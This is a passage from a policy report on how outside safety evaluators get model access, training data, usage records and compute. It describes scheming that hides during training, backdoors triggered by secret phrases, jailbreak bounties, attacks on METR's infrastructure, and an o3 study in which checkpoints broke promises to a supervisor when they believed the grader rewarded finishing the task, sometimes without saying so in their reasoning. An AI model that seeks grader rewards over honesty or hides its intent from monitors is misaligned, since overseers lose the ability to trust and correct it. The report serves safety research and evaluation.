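Many of the safeguards are routine in cybersecurity, but some are more demanding, such as secure enclaves, which run agreed code on encrypted data that the machine's operator cannot read. In the paper's scheme, developers alone are responsible for every technical safeguard, and they share responsibility with evaluators for the contract terms and nearly all the procedures. Developers that consider some form of access too dangerous can therefore often make it safer themselves.

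Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access, partly because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user. But their list of safeguards has no entry for tampering. Isolated fine-tuning, which they propose against jailbreaks, would presumably help, since a developer can delete the altered copy after the test.

The ratings are expert judgements about how useful access would be to an attacker. They don't measure how often evaluators leak or misuse what they receive, and most of the paper's real-world examples did not involve evaluators. They also don't account for how much of the risk would exist without evaluator access. Query access is rated high for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can try to bypass them once a model is on sale.

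Hurel and colleagues borrow the names AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but define the levels differently. Raw reasoning text belongs to AL1 in Charnock's scheme and to AL2 in Hurel's. A contract that promised "AL1 access" without defining it would not settle whether the evaluator could read a model's reasoning.

### Attacks on METR

Outside organisations do attract attackers, as METR found twice in 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had deliberately put the server online behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its API key, the credential that let it use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the company had given METR for free.

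METR was slow to notice because its normal work also uses models heavily and produces many spurious errors. It wasn't paying for the credits, so it received no bill, and at the time it had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no sensitive access. METR limited the damage by separating sensitive work from ordinary work, although a spending cap set by the developer would have limited it further.

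In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The attackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into revealing credentials. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public transcript viewer. The database should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also held some from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

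The May exposure is the kind of accident that Hurel and colleagues rate as a high risk for evaluation data. METR had taken the faulty service offline during the attack and restored it without noticing the flaw. These details come from METR's own account, which it showed to several AI companies before publication. However, a security consultancy had checked METR's findings on the March theft. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and expanded its monitoring.

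Developers can fairly cite both incidents when they ask evaluators to demonstrate good security. But the requirement favours organisations that can afford to meet it. METR is one of the larger safety organisations and still made basic mistakes, so a university group of five would probably struggle to meet the same standard. Access that keeps sensitive material on the developer's machines would leave such a group with less to protect.

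### What evaluators go without

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the outside testing that nine developers arranged before releasing their flagship models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, used public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered, so much of the information comes from the companies themselves.

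| Developer and model | Outside testers named | Longest testing window | Fullest access reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not specified | Pre-release checkpoint with full reasoning text |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, CAISI | Over two and up to three weeks | Version without refusal training or filters; reasoning text for evaluators who require it |
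| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Over two and up to three weeks | Safety filters off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and five others | Not specified | Version without refusal training or filters |

The institute found little or nothing for the other five developers. Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no such testing, xAI's documentation didn't specify any, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had not publicly mentioned any.

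Three weeks is 15 working days, so even the longest windows at OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell short of the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues set. Google DeepMind's window had also shrunk since the previous edition of the comparison, in which the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded more than three and up to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI claimed more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name the evaluators, so the claim is hard to check.

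A short access window mostly prevents evaluators from following up on their first results. Automated tests may fit into two weeks, but if an odd result appears near the end, evaluators have no time to find out whether it reflects a real danger or a fault in the test. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also capped the number of queries, although at higher levels than customers get, so evaluators could not always make up for the short window by running more tests at once.

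Some companies give outside evaluators a model's reasoning text, but it is unclear whether others do. Anthropic gave it to UK AISI in full, while the Index entries for Google DeepMind and Meta don't mention it. Apollo tested Muse Spark for evaluation awareness, but the Index doesn't show whether Apollo saw the model's reasoning. Apollo needed the reasoning text for its experiment on o3, which involved editing passages where o3's reasoning raised the possibility of a test.

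Turning off the filters, as Google DeepMind did, does not remove the safeguards trained into the model itself. The filters are separate programs, so the model may still refuse to answer without them, and the evaluator has to guess whether it could have answered. The Forum concedes only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include such a version in their lowest level of access.

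These differences make it very hard to compare companies. Apollo tested models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but the companies reported different terms of access. If Apollo found less deception in one model than in another, the cause could be the model, the testing time or the material Apollo could read. The Forum acknowledges that results are hard to compare and attributes this to a lack of technical standards for evaluations. Common terms of access would remove another obstacle, and only the developers can agree to them voluntarily.

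Companies have not steadily retreated from outside testing. The 2025 comparison reported no outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, but Meta named eight outside organisations for Muse Spark. Z.ai moved the other way, having reported tests in 2025 by a Chinese government institute with no limit on queries. For all nine flagship models, however, the institute found no mention of independent experts checking the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities.

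### Testing without permission

A researcher who has no agreement with a developer can still test a released model as a paying customer, but is then bound by the customer contract. A serious safety test involves asking the model for things that usage policies prohibit, and it can look the same as an attack to the developer.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often said they supported independent research but did not clearly explain when testing would break their rules. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, yet many researchers hesitated to test its models. The image generator Midjourney had more explicit terms, which threatened account suspension or legal action. They also warned that if someone knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You". The paper cites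 these terms as a deterrent to copyright research.

The proposed remedy was a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue or suspend people who test its models in good faith and follow stated rules. Security researchers have long worked under similar promises when they look for flaws in software. The drawback is that the company has to tell honest testers from attackers, sometimes only after the testing has happened. Requiring testers to report what they find makes this easier.

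Meta offers a limited safe harbour. Its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, has covered Meta AI since 2023 and protects researchers who act in good faith and comply fully with its terms. According to the institute's comparison, the part that covers Meta AI is restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Someone testing whether the model deceives users would therefore get little protection. The comparison mentions no safe harbour at other developers, but it describes their bounty programmes and not their full terms of service, so some may offer protection elsewhere.

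Bounties authorise some safety testing. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first to defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on five biological questions. Both companies choose the participants and bind them to confidentiality. Google's bounty is open to almost anyone and lets researchers decide when to publish if they give notice. xAI's bounty excludes model behaviour and safety. In each case the company chooses the question, so a bounty is a poor substitute for a safe harbour when a researcher wants to study something the company hasn't thought of.

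### Restricted releases in 2026

A safe harbour helps researchers only if they can get an account. In 2026 developers and the US government began to restrict who could use some of the strongest models. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, to selected partners who would use it for defence. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February, gave vetted cybersecurity researchers models that refuse fewer requests.

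Government restrictions followed in June. An executive order proposed that developers voluntarily show models that meet a classified threshold to the US government before anyone else. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid breaking the order. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

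There are good security reasons to release such models in stages. But safety organisations without an agreement could previously get at least black-box access once a model was generally released. When a company admits only selected users, these organisations lose even that access and cannot repeat the tests of the evaluators it did admit. Programmes for cyber defenders don't solve this problem for groups that study deception or biological risks. Restricted release also limits independent publication, because OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval only if they ran their tests on the released model.

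Restrictions by nationality could exclude even established evaluators. An order barring all foreign nationals would, as worded, cover most of the staff of UK AISI and any foreign researcher at an American nonprofit. Excluded groups can test open-weight models instead, some of which come close to the frontier on cybersecurity benchmarks. But according to RUSI, closed models are still the best at reasoning about exploiting software, so tests on open models could miss the capabilities that led to the restrictions.

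RUSI accepts the case for tiers of access but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how an excluded group can appeal. If a threshold is classified, the criteria are unpublished, and a safety organisation planning next year's work cannot use them to work out which models it will be able to test.

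## How can outsiders study training data and usage records?

Evaluators can learn how a model behaves by testing it, but to study how it came to behave that way or what people do with it after release, they need the developer's training and usage data. Companies share this data even less readily than access to their models.

Evaluators with access to the training data can, for example, check whether a model was trained on test questions by searching the data for them, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. Without access, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as the model scoring much higher on old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty.

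Training data can also show where a dangerous skill came from. A model that gives expert answers about modifying viruses may have learned them from a few specialist papers or worked them out from ordinary biology. Removing the papers would help only in the first case.

A model that falsely reports finishing a task may have learned to do so from faulty fine-tuning examples or from being rewarded for false reports during reinforcement learning. Rollouts and their rewards would help an evaluator tell which. In the auditing game described earlier, every team that found the model's hidden objective had both its weights and its training data.

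### Apollo's proposal for training-run assessments

In *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, published in July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders should routinely examine how a developer trained a model. The proposal covers post-training, meaning the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Apollo's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

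The proposal is based on the idea that scheming may be easier to detect halfway through training than at the end. Apollo argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is hard to understand. A model that has just discovered the benefits of faking good behaviour probably still has to work through the idea in its reasoning text, and sometimes misbehaves when the developer can see it.

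Further training could remove both kinds of evidence without removing the goal. Penalising the misbehaviour that the developer notices may teach the model to be more careful not to get caught. Penalties for long reasoning discourage it from spelling out familiar steps, and training it to sound helpful and harmless may change how it words its reasoning. A developer who finds alarming passages in that reasoning may add fine-tuning examples with nicer-looking reasoning.

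Apollo thinks it somewhat more likely than not that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. Its evidence includes a comparison of two OpenAI models on its own tests, in which GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. Apollo suggests that GPT-5.6 may recognise the tests so easily that it doesn't need to reason about them. But the comparison is only weak evidence, because the two models differ in other ways.

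The proposed assessments have three tiers:

| Tier | What the evaluator examines | What it could reveal | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Copies of the model saved during training, with their reasoning text | A tendency that appeared and later became hard to see | Competitors could use large amounts of reasoning text to copy the model |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning examples, reinforcement-learning environments, reward models and rollouts | Whether training rewarded the behaviour, and how it started | The evaluator learns valuable details of the developer's methods |
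| Process reviews | A log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded | Whether repeated corrections taught the model to hide a problem | Nobody knows how much correction is too much |

In the simplest version of a checkpoint evaluation, the developer runs a fixed set of the evaluator's tests and returns the results. Apollo thinks companies could try this immediately. It would prefer evaluators to query the checkpoints directly so that they can follow up on odd results.

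Outsiders need a model's training rollouts to find out whether a behaviour occurred in training, because checkpoints don't record this. A model might fake good behaviour on Apollo's tests without ever having done so on its training tasks. If it did so on those tasks and scored well, training repeatedly rewarded it for scheming, which would be much more worrying.

Process reviews examine how a developer changes training when a model misbehaves. If a model starts cheating on coding tasks, for example, the developer can sensibly return to an earlier checkpoint, repair the scoring program and resume training. But a developer that keeps changing the training until the warning signs disappear may end up selecting a model that avoids triggering them. A log of these decisions would let an outsider see how often this happened, and Apollo thinks companies would find the log much easier to share than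 the data.

### Objections and possible pilots

A model's training history matters to safety when a problem is hard to find in the final model but left traces in training. For example, a developer could train a model to hide a skill unless the user enters a secret phrase. An outsider is very unlikely to guess the phrase, but it would appear in the training data. For problems that are easy to test for in the final model, Apollo accepts the objection that the history shouldn't matter because only the released model can harm the public. If an early checkpoint used slurs and the final model doesn't, the early behaviour is irrelevant to safety.

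The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. A developer can protect information that is valuable only in bulk by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. These limits don't stop an evaluator from remembering a key detail of an algorithm after reading one sentence, so developers usually rely on a confidentiality agreement to protect such details.

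Apollo therefore suggests starting with small pilots. A developer could choose two checkpoints that were close together in training but behaved very differently, and share only the data used between them. It could also give access to an old training run whose methods had lost most of their commercial value. In a third design, the evaluator writes instructions for a model that scans the data, and the developer runs the scan and returns the scores. The evaluator would probably still need to read some examples to check whether the instructions worked.

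Outsiders also lack experience with this kind of data. Developers have little reason to share their most sensitive data with evaluators who have no established method for examining it, and evaluators can't develop the method without the data. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs, but argues that they mostly look for faults that hurt the product, which well-hidden scheming might not do.

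From talking to developers' staff, Apollo has the impression that the staff expect to trace nearly every failure to a local fault in the data, such as a bad set of examples. Apollo worries that developers' alignment teams have a strong incentive to reach this conclusion. The staff may well be right, and inspecting the data would be a good way to find out.

Apollo expects little delay to releases, because outsiders could work while training continued. But the developer's engineers would still have to set up the access and explain what the evaluators were looking at. Apollo also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it stands to gain if companies adopt the idea.

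### What checkpoints of o3 revealed

A study by Apollo and OpenAI, published the same month, gives some idea of what checkpoints can reveal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning had made OpenAI's o3 more inclined to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores its attempts. Ordinary tests can't easily measure this, because a model that seeks high scores and one that seeks to help behave the same way whenever the grader rewards helpfulness.

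In one transcript, which the researchers call cherry-picked, a user asked for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure the tendency properly, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewarded one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens of these documents. The documents described what the authorities wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the model had no behaviour to imitate.

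If G is the grader, D is the other authority and R is how often the model shows a behaviour f, the measure is:

gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

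They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
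| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary on OpenAI's research blog, from a test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

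*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also checked its method on three versions of an open-weight model, which the researchers had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. The paper's synthetic documents are public, so other groups can try the method on open-weight models.

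These results don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it, because the checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused run without safety training. The 87% is also close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before seeing any of the documents. Most of the gap therefore comes from the documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty, which made the model behave much better. This is still a concern, because a model that keeps promises mainly when it thinks the grader rewards honesty may break them when it thinks otherwise.

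Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have missed some of the behaviour. In evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour, two checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about the grader in only 30–32%.

The study needed more than Apollo's first tier would provide, because the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints as well as querying them. OpenAI staff co-wrote it, so it was a collaboration and not an independent audit, although OpenAI did publish an unflattering result. The checkpoints show that the tendency grew during training, but not which environments encouraged it. Outsiders would need the data inspections in Apollo's second tier to find that out.

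### What disclosure laws reveal

Two laws require developers to publish some information about training data, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for copyright holders and consumers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for these summaries in July 2025. Models released since August 2025 need a summary, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to publish one.

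Under the template, providers report the size of their training data in very broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers must name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources, including licensed data, users' data and synthetic data. If they collected web pages themselves, they must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

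California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the kinds of data and at least a general range for the number of data points. They must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material, whether they bought or licensed any of it, when they collected it and how they cleaned it.

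Developers published general descriptions of their training data before these duties applied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, lists public web pages up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. According to the card, Anthropic removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the data. An evaluator could learn the broad types of data from this description but could not use it to check any particular claim about the model.

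The two laws would add some detail, but not the kind that safety work needs:

| Evaluator's question | What the required summaries offer | What the evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model train on the test questions? | Names of large public datasets and, in the EU, the largest web domains | A way to search the full text |
| Did the developer remove dangerous biology? | A general account of how it processed the data | The filter, the removed documents and a sample of what remained |
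| Did training reward deception? | Broad descriptions of the data used after pretraining | Environments, scoring rules and rollouts with their rewards |

Suppose a developer says it removed virology papers from its training data. An EU summary might show that the developer collected pages from a large archive of scientific papers, but not which papers remained after filtering. A few hundred documents could matter a great deal to a biological-risk evaluator and still be far too few to affect the summary's list of domains.

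The summaries are useful for narrower purposes. If a developer names a public dataset that contains a benchmark, an evaluator has good reason to distrust the model's score on that benchmark. A summary also puts the developer's claims on record, so that a regulator or a later auditor with more access can check them. But even a more detailed list of sources would not be evidence of what a model learned.

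### What open training data makes possible

Some developers publish the data itself. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, releases the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo language models along with the weights. Anyone can search the data for test questions or compare a checkpoint with the data used to train it up to that point.

Ai2's tool OLMoTrace finds passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data, and keeps the longer and more distinctive ones. It then retrieves documents that contain them and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The search covers trillions of tokens in seconds because Ai2 indexes the text in advance.

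A match between a model's output and a training document shows that the model could have learned the phrase there, but it doesn't prove that it did. The model might have given the same answer without that document, and it can also express what it learned in completely different words. Tracing is therefore good at finding copied text and possible sources, but it can't establish what caused a behaviour.

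A more direct way to establish a cause is to train the model again without the suspected data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for dangerous biology. The team, from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that develops open language models), UK AISI and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model trained without material on certain topics would lack knowledge of them even after someone tampered with its weights.

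The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had removed material related to biological threats. The models had the same architecture and amount of training, so the filtering would be the likely cause of any difference in their knowledge.

The filter had up to two stages. A language model compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 specialist documents. Any training document that contained at least two of the terms went to a classifier, a smaller model that checked whether the text was about the unwanted topics. Because most documents never reached the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

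In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96% of the documents there. The researchers detected no loss in unrelated abilities, even with the strict filter.

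The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics. They also resisted attempts to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning on biothreat-related text, for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had lasted less than a tenth as long. The result suggests that such safeguards mostly suppress knowledge, whereas filtering prevents the model from acquiring much of it.

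Filtering didn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A technique called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped prevent this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

### How far the findings apply to closed models

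*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that a developer can limit what a small model learns by changing its training data. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which are much larger and train on much more text. A frontier model might recover missing facts from scattered hints that a smaller one couldn't use, and a filter that misses a small share of the documents it should remove would miss more of them in a larger dataset.

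The test was also limited. For safety, the researchers used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for real biothreat expertise and trained the unfiltered model only until it got half of them right. Guessing among the four options would get a quarter right. An experiment at this level can't show how filtering would affect a model that already surpassed most biologists.

Tamper resistance matters most for open-weight models, since anyone can fine-tune them. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and block harmful answers, so tamper resistance would matter mainly if someone stole the weights or misused a fine-tuning service.

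The method may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. A filter can recognise virology papers because they are fairly distinct from other text, but a habit such as pleasing the grader can develop through reinforcement learning even if no pretraining document describes it. Researchers can use open models to work out which experiments to run and which records to request, but only a closed model's developer can provide the records that show whether the same thing happened in that model.

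O'Brien and colleagues published their models and data, so other groups can study the effects of filtering without paying for the training again. An outsider still can't confirm that a frontier developer applied a similar filter. Poor performance on biology questions would be consistent with filtering, but also with the developer having trained the model to withhold information it had learned.

### Anthropic's pilot with usage data

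Privacy is a bigger obstacle to studying usage data than trade secrets are. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers chose the questions but did not read the conversations. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had publicly run independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

Anthropic chose three partners with which it already had relationships: a Stanford group that studies language technology, an Oxford group that studies how people process information, and METR. The work began in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the process.

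Each team first agreed terms with Anthropic. The company could review the work for accuracy and for anything that would compromise user privacy, reveal confidential business information or help people break its rules. Within those limits, the teams could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic.

The teams then wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation, such as what task the user was working on. Anthropic helped them fit the questions to its analysis tool, Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio. The teams tested the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, because they could check Claude's answers against the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions.

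For each team, Anthropic ran the questions on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats on Claude.ai, and METR studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For multiple-choice and numerical questions, the tool counted the answers. For open-ended questions, it grouped similar answers into clusters, and Claude described each cluster. The tool dropped any cluster with too few conversations or users.

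Anthropic staff checked every cluster before sharing the results. Depending on the study, they altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the open-ended clusters, covering 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. They also withdrew all of Oxford's results for one question because they suspected that its wording had misled Claude. The teams had about 60 days to analyse the results and send Anthropic a first draft. Anthropic later published the grouped data.

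Anthropic also asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published clusters. They had two weeks and $1,000 in credits. They didn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to require more users per cluster.

### What the grouped results hide

The first of the teams' papers, Stanford's *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined how people divide work with Claude. It found that users directed the work, with Claude assisting, in 72% of conversations. When Anthropic described the pilot in August, Oxford and METR had only early results. METR's suggested that newer models save users more time, but this finding depends on Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

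Percentages in grouped results are easy to misread. According to Anthropic's summary, over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. The Stanford figure is 56%, but it excludes the 34% of conversations with no task to assess. The share of all conversations is about 37%.

Accuracy is harder to judge. For each question, the Stanford researchers labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a Claude model, which at first matched 56% of the time. They then revised the wording of the questions until all the labels for those ten conversations matched. This helps find bad questions, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million new conversations, because the sample was small and the researchers had used it to improve the wording.

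WildChat also contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude normally handles. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's real traffic. The pilot's design prevented anyone from reading Claude's conversations to find the errors, which ruled out even a small check like the one in METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). That study checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes in the labels.

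A more serious limit for safety research is that, according to Anthropic, the pilot's cluster descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, partly because the tool's instructions favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. If a question asks Claude to name a fault in every conversation, Claude will name one even where there is none. Anthropic therefore advises against using open-ended clusters to estimate how common a harm is. Multiple-choice questions are better for counting, but the tool's published accuracy figures cover only the topics of conversations, not judgements about behaviour or emotion.

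Accounts also differ on what Anthropic removed. Shao and colleagues write that it removed conversations that broke its usage policies, which made up fewer than 5% of the total. Anthropic says it shared most of the clusters describing misuse and withheld only details of how people got around its safeguards. A researcher counting attempts at misuse would need to know which account is right, because the first implies that much of the relevant data was missing.

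### Who controls the questions

The pilot let outsiders choose their questions and publish their conclusions, but Anthropic selected the partners, ran and paid for the analysis, and had the final say over which results to share. It also excluded business customers and people who reach Claude through the API, so the studies can't show what happens when companies build Claude into their own products.

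Anthropic's own researchers face fewer limits than outside teams. One of their studies used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, while METR received a sample from a single short window. They can also revise their questions over several weeks using real conversations. Anthropic says that repeated privacy reviews would have made this impractical for the outside teams, and that even the simpler process was slow and took a lot of staff time. It has invited other researchers to express interest but has not committed to a larger programme.

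Researchers can get usage records without going through the developer by asking users for their conversations. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from people who had agreed to share them and were paid through a data company. The researchers worked with the text after direct identifiers were removed. Having the text lets researchers check whether a label fits the conversation it describes, and the AI company cannot veto the work. But people who agree to sell their histories may differ from other users, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to volunteer.

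A company's own logs avoid that bias, but outsiders who study them depend on the company's rules. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed Bing Copilot conversations after a review by Microsoft Research and reported only results that combined data from more than 200 users. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms, but Anthropic's three partners had no comparable right to Claude's records and could study them only because Anthropic agreed.

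## Where can safety organisations get compute, and who pays for it?

Permission to test a model is of little use to a group that can't afford the computing to do it. The cost runs from a few hundred dollars to more than any nonprofit could raise, depending on whether the group wants to run a model, study its internals or train one. The three budgets below use round numbers. Where a group rents its own hardware, they assume $2.50 an hour per GPU, though shortages or long contracts could change that price considerably.

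### Running a test suite

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a closed model completes software tasks on its own. The evaluator has 228 tasks, the same number as in the suite METR adopted in January 2026, and runs the model six times on each because a single success could be luck. In each run, the model works as an agent, which means it takes a step, such as editing a file, sees the result and decides what to do next. Assume each run uses 3 million input tokens and 0.1 million output tokens, and the developer charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

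cost of one run = 3 × $4 + 0.1 × $20 = $14

cost of the suite = 228 × 6 × $14 = $19,152

Input makes up most of the bill because the model rereads the whole transcript at every step. If each step adds t tokens and the run takes n steps, then:

total input = t × (1 + 2 + … + n) = t × n(n + 1)/2

A 50-step task that uses 3 million input tokens adds about 2,350 new tokens per step. A task with ten times as many steps needs ten times the output but about 98 times the input. Evaluators can limit this growth by cutting or summarising older parts of the transcript. Developers also often charge less for text the model has just processed, and the last column assumes a 90% discount.

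| Tasks | Full price | With discount on repeated input |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | $19,000 | $5,000 |
| Ten times longer, older text cut to keep input per step constant | $192,000 | $50,000 |
| Ten times longer, full transcript kept | $1.64 million | $194,000 |

The full transcript in the last row would reach nearly 1.2 million tokens, more than many models can read at once, so a real bill would probably fall between the last two rows.

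Evaluators need longer tasks. The tasks METR originally used for its measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), and frontier models could already complete many of them. METR has been building longer tasks, so its costs will tend to rise as models improve.

At $19,000, computing is a small part of the cost of a full audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest Assurance Level costs $300,000 to $600,000. They put the second level at $1 million or more, and the top two at several million dollars a year. Staff probably account for much of this. Few people understand both the technology and how companies govern it. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that those who do often get lucrative offers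 from the companies they would audit. But if tasks were ten times longer and there were no discount or trimming, computing alone would cost more than an entire lowest-level audit.

### Studying a large open model

Outside researchers who want to study a model's internals mostly have to use open-weight models. The largest have around a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A GPU with 80 GB of memory, a common size in data centres, holds less than a tenth of that:

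1,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12.5, so at least 13 GPUs

This leaves very little room for the text the model is working on. Servers usually contain eight GPUs, so a realistic minimum is two full servers. Sixteen GPUs at $2.50 each per hour cost $40 an hour, or about $6,700 a week and $350,000 a year if they run continuously. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but not memory, because the model may need any of them for the next token.

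Changing the model takes far more memory than reading it. Training every parameter usually requires storing about 16 bytes for each one to keep track of how it should change, so a trillion parameters would need at least 200 GPUs. Researchers can avoid most of this by training only a small number of added parameters, but a negative result is then less convincing, because full training might have brought out an ability that this method missed.

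Much interpretability research doesn't need a model this large. An eight-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU even at two bytes per parameter, so a student can study it for $2.50 an hour.

### Training a model

A standard rule estimates the arithmetic needed to train a language model:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process works out how to correct it. For one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, trained to test data filtering, this gives:

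6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

If a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the nominal top speed of Nvidia's H100, one such model takes about 15,800 GPU-hours to train and costs about $40,000. A comparison needs at least two models, and failed runs add to the cost.

By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is about 22,000 times as much and would cost roughly $870 million at the same price and speed. No safety organisation could pay for one such run, let alone two that differ only in their training data.

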